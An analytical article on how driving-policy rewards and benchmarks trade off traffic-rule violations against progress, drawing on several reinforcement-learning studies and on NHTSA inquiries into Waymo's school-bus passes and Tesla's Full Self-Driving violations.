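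Huang and colleagues instead put progress into the reward. They trained the critic that supplies a planner's cost, at first without a reward for reaching the destination. This caused a problem even though they did not penalize driving. Suppose obeying a rule earns 0.5 points per step. Ignoring discounting, a state 100 steps from the destination is then worth 50 points, and a state 10 steps away is worth only 5. The critic learns to assign lower values to states closer to the destination, because the vehicle stops earning points when it arrives.

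They fixed this by adding a second reward, which grows with the distance covered and the rate of progress. Rule robustness has a weight of 10 and progress a weight of 8, so one point of progress offsets a loss of 0.8 points of robustness. The equivalent distance in metres depends on how the two scores are scaled. Offsetting a robustness loss of 0.1 takes 1.25 metres of progress if each metre scores 0.1, or 12.5 metres if each metre scores 0.01.

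Each of the three training phases covers one rule, and all three use the same weights. Keeping a safe distance is therefore weighted the same relative to progress as not passing on the right, although Huang and colleagues rank safe distance highest of the three rules and not passing on the right lowest. An engineer who combines the three critics in one planner has to choose another set of weights.

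The third option is to give progress a rank. In their example of the broken-down car, Halder and colleagues rank progress above lane keeping, so the vehicle passes it. In their 12-rule tests, however, lane keeping ranks sixth, traffic flow tenth and keeping to a schedule twelfth. If the planner applied these 12 rules to the broken-down car, waiting would break only the schedule rule, because the flow rule does not apply behind a slow vehicle. Passing would break the higher-ranked lane rule, so the vehicle would wait. It would still leave its lane for an ambulance, because the ambulance rule ranks third.

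The schedule rule also checks only where the vehicle is at the end of the planning period, which is three seconds in these tests. Even if ranked highest, the rule would favour pulling out only if this got the vehicle further along the road within those three seconds, no matter how much time pulling out would save later.

### Prices, allowances and strict orders

With a weight, a large enough gain in progress can justify any rule violation. A budget limits how much violation is allowed. Under a strict order, no gain on a lower rule can justify a worse result on a higher one. The table applies each method to a blocked lane, with a weight that treats one second outside the lane as equal to 20 metres of progress and a budget of 10 seconds outside the lane per drive.

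| Method | 5 s outside the lane to gain 50 m | 5 s outside to gain 1 km | 60 s outside to gain 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Wait | Pass | Wait |
| Allowance | Pass | Pass | Wait |
| Strict order, lane keeping first | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Strict order, progress first | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A fixed penalty for each second of violation is the only method here that compares the size of the gain with the size of the breach, but it sets no upper limit on the breach. If the penalty for each second is equivalent to losing 20 metres of progress, a vehicle would spend ten minutes on the wrong side of the road to gain a little over 12 kilometres. The same penalty also has to cover every situation, including those where oncoming traffic makes a second outside the lane far more dangerous.

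The allowance caps the total violation time but doesn't restrict what the vehicle uses it for. A vehicle that uses five seconds to gain 50 metres has only five left if it later meets a real obstruction. A well-trained policy would save the allowance for situations where a violation gains the most progress, provided it could predict what lay ahead.

Wang and colleagues' budget is looser for any single drive because it applies to the average over many. It also implies a penalty weight, the multiplier λ, which training adjusts to fit the budget the engineer chose.

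A strict priority order is easy to predict, but both orderings produce absurd results. If lane keeping comes first, the vehicle waits behind the breakdown however long that takes. If progress comes first, it would drive in the oncoming lane for a minute to get one metre further. Severity bands prevent the second problem if the extra metre doesn't change the progress band, but the engineer has to choose the limit between bands.

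A strict order makes sense for collisions with people, since few would accept one to save any amount of time. It suits lane keeping less well, because crossing the same white line matters a great deal on a blind bend but hardly at all when passing a broken-down car on an empty road. The law makes an exception for cases like the breakdown, and a reward can do something similar by reducing the penalty for a violation when the exception applies.

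### A discount for blocked lanes

In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) built such a reward. They created 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with an object blocking the lane on an 80-metre route. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but makes an exception when the lane is blocked, so the agent has to cross the line, pass the object and return.

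The agent's input is a 128 by 128 pixel overhead image of the road and the planned route. It chooses the vehicle's lateral position at the end of the next short trajectory. The speed and duration are fixed, and a conventional controller follows the resulting path. The first 3,000 of the 40,000 training steps covered ordinary driving without obstacles, so that the agent learned to follow the rules before learning when to break them.

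The reward has these parts:

- **Finishing:** 60 points for reaching the end of the route in the correct lateral position, or 10 for reaching it elsewhere.
- **Speed:** minus 1 point per metre travelled at less than 10 or more than 50 km/h.
- **Collision:** minus 1 point, times a scale factor, if the planned trajectory includes a collision.
- **Lane:** minus 1 point per metre travelled, times another scale factor, if any part of the planned trajectory is outside the lane.
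- **Road:** minus 1 point per metre travelled if any part of the planned trajectory is off the road.

When the vehicle approaches an obstacle, the program multiplies the lane and road penalties by 0.1 and leaves the collision penalty unchanged. The speed penalty depends on the distance travelled, so a stationary car incurs none. Parking therefore scores zero, and only the finishing reward gives the agent an incentive to move.

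Bogdoll and colleagues don't give the scale factors. If the lane factor is 1, the finishing reward of 60 offsets the penalty for 60 metres outside the lane under normal conditions and 600 metres under the exception. An agent that needs 30 metres outside the lane to pass the object would score 60 − 30 = 30 without the discount and 60 − 3 = 57 with it. Waiting would score zero, so passing would be the best choice on an 80-metre route even without the discount.

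The discount could still help the agent discover this choice. Early in training, an agent that pulls out will often fail to finish. If it travels 30 metres outside the lane and then stops, it loses 30 points without the discount but only 3 with it. With the larger loss, the agent may stop pulling out before it has ever reached the end.

The discount also shows that this reward preserves little of a rulebook's strict priority. Collisions rank above lane keeping, but if both scale factors are 1, a planned collision incurs the same penalty as being one metre outside the lane in normal driving, or ten metres under the exception. An agent that crashes will usually also lose the finishing reward, and that loss is a much stronger deterrent than the penalty. The ranking itself protects other road users only to the extent that the collision factor is large.

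### What the discount added

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Bogdoll and colleagues trained versions with and without the trajectory planner and the discount. Without the planner, the agent chose acceleration and steering directly. They began with two learning algorithms: Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action, and DreamerV3, which also learns a model of its surroundings and trains inside it.

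| Agent's output | Lane and road penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct controls | Always full | Both algorithms failed to learn the task |
| Direct controls | Discounted near obstacles | No clear improvement for either |
| Planned trajectories | Always full | DreamerV3 learned much faster and performed much better |
| Planned trajectories | Discounted near obstacles | DreamerV3 improved further but did not always succeed |

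The trajectory planner made the biggest difference. The agent that paid full penalties also learned to pass obstacles, which fits the arithmetic above. Bogdoll and colleagues report training curves but not final success rates, so the size of the extra gain from the discount is hard to judge.

In most of the failures, the vehicle returned to its lane too early. The reward may contribute to this in two ways. The penalty for each metre outside the lane is reduced only in a limited area around the obstacle, and is ten times higher beyond it. The agent also earns 50 more points for finishing in its lane than outside it. However, an agent that misjudged the obstacle's length would also return too early. Training with the reduced penalty extended by a few metres would help to separate the two explanations.

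Another limitation is that all 1,000 scenarios contain a blocked lane, so an agent that always crossed the line and came back later could do well. A test of whether the agent had learned the exception, rather than just the manoeuvre, would include similar-looking scenes where crossing is illegal, such as a queue at a red light. Bogdoll and colleagues also don't describe any oncoming traffic, although a driver who wants to use such an exception mainly needs to know whether the road is clear.

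The program that reduces the penalty gets the obstacle's position from the simulator's ground truth. A car that learned from real traffic would need a detector for exceptions, and the detector's mistakes would lead to wrong penalties. If it mistook the last car in a queue for a breakdown, the agent would receive only a tenth of the normal penalty for crossing the line to overtake the queue. If it missed a real breakdown, the agent would receive the full penalty for a lawful manoeuvre. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest replacing the ground truth with a separate module, which would have to distinguish queues from breakdowns.

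### Drivers that may break any rule

An earlier experiment applied the same penalty for breaking any rule, with no exceptions. In *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) trained simulated drivers on a small network of one-way roads with 40 cars and no traffic lights. They wanted to see what happens when a driver can break a rule and be penalized, instead of having software block the action.

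There were three rules. Drivers had to slow to a fifth of their top speed at junctions, keep enough distance to stop behind the car ahead, and use the rightmost lane when it was free. At each step, the reward was

speed / top speed − number of rules broken

A driver at top speed who breaks one rule therefore earns 1 − 1 = 0 points for that step, the same as a parked car. At any lower speed, breaking a rule earns less than parking. Breaking a rule can raise the driver's total only if it lets the driver earn more later. If a driver is stuck behind a wreck and breaks a rule for five steps to get past, the driver loses at most five points. Driving on at a fifth of top speed earns 0.2 points per step, which makes up the loss within 25 steps, or five seconds.

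Talamini and colleagues trained one group of drivers with this reward and another with speed alone, and repeated the training 20 times. The drivers trained with rules were slower and had fewer collisions. Their speeds also varied less from car to car, which the researchers interpret as a sign of fairness. The drivers trained without rules were faster, but the wrecks from their own collisions got in their way and slowed them down. Obeying the rules therefore reduced speed overall but also helped progress by keeping the road clear.

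The difference grew when the researchers varied the traffic from 10 to 80 cars. Without rules, collisions kept rising with the number of cars. With rules, collisions stayed much lower, but beyond a certain point extra cars no longer increased the total distance travelled because the roads were congested. A reward calculated for one car at a time doesn't include the delay that car causes to others.

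Part of the slowness may come from an error in the distance rule. Talamini and colleagues give the stopping distance as 2av², where a is the braking rate and v the speed, but the correct formula is v²/(2a). With their braking rate of 2, the printed formula gives a distance 16 times too long. A driver can see 50 units ahead, and the program uses 50 as the distance to the next car when none is in view. If the program uses the printed formula, a driver on an empty road breaks the rule at anything above 7% of top speed. With the correct formula, the driver would break it above 26%, which is still a strange result for a rule about following distance.

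The researchers conclude that the rules act as guidelines, because a driver could, for example, overtake illegally if this were the only way to avoid a crash. The reward does allow this, since it penalizes violations but doesn't forbid them. However, the researchers measured speed, collisions and total reward, not how often drivers broke each rule or why. They also tested only penalties of 0 and 1. Testing penalties in between would show how much progress drivers lose for each additional unit of compliance, which an engineer needs to know to choose the penalty.

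### What benchmarks reward

Developers also tune their systems for public benchmarks, so the way a benchmark weighs rule violations against progress can influence designs that never use that weighting as a cost. Chang and colleagues object that the weights in nuPlan and NAVSIM don't express explicit priorities.

The original NAVSIM score is zero if the vehicle causes a collision with another road user or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise it is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2). A car that stands still on an open road gets zero for progress and full marks for the other two, so it scores 7/12, or 58%. Crossing a solid line does not directly lower the score if the vehicle stays within the drivable area.

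In nuPlan's closed-loop test, where the software controls the vehicle throughout, the vehicle scores zero if it covers less than 20% of the distance that the human driver in the recording covered along the route. Standing still therefore scores zero if the human moved on. Causing a collision, leaving the drivable area or driving too far against the traffic can also reduce the score to zero. The remaining score is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5), compliance with the speed limit (4) and comfort (2).

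These weights can give two very different drives the same score. A car that obeys the speed limit but covers only 20% of the human's distance scores (1 + 5 + 4 + 2)/16 = 75%. A car that covers the full distance but speeds enough to get no points for the speed limit scores (5 + 5 + 0 + 2)/16, which is also 75%. The minimum for progress rules out a car that stays parked, but it doesn't prevent ties like this one.

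### What regulators count

Regulators examine traffic violations regardless of what the vehicle gained from them. For example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has open cases on two companies.

The first concerns how Waymo's robotaxis respond to stopped school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because vehicles could slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a recall query into whether the update fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected vehicle had the new software.

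Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's count if most of the later incidents happened during the winter, but a citation also requires someone to witness or record the violation. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to a case summary in The Machine Record, an online registry.

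NHTSA opened the query on 6 November 2026 and has not yet reached a finding. Most of the incidents happened after the update, but that doesn't prove the update made matters worse, since the number of vehicles and the number of people watching them may also have grown.

The second company is Tesla. In October 2025, NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six reports, a car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

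In a newer case, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened the case on 9 October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The file lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries.

The vehicles' behaviour in these cases doesn't show how the companies' software weighs the law against progress. A vehicle might pass a school bus because its planner penalizes waiting too heavily, because its cameras missed the stop arm, or because its software got the road layout wrong. NHTSA's query into Waymo is meant to determine the causes.

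The school-bus rule shows why reducing penalties when a lane is blocked could be risky. A school bus that has stopped to let children off is also a stationary vehicle blocking the lane, so an exception that mentions only stationary vehicles would lower the penalty for passing it when the law forbids passing. The detector would need to recognise the flashing lights and stop arm, and the engineer would need to write another rule that cancels the exception.

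A limit that may look strict for a single car can also allow frequent violations across a fleet. If an engineer allowed one illegal pass for every 10,000 stopped school buses, and each of the 2,895 vehicles in the Waymo query met one such bus per school day, the fleet would pass a bus illegally about once every three and a half school days.
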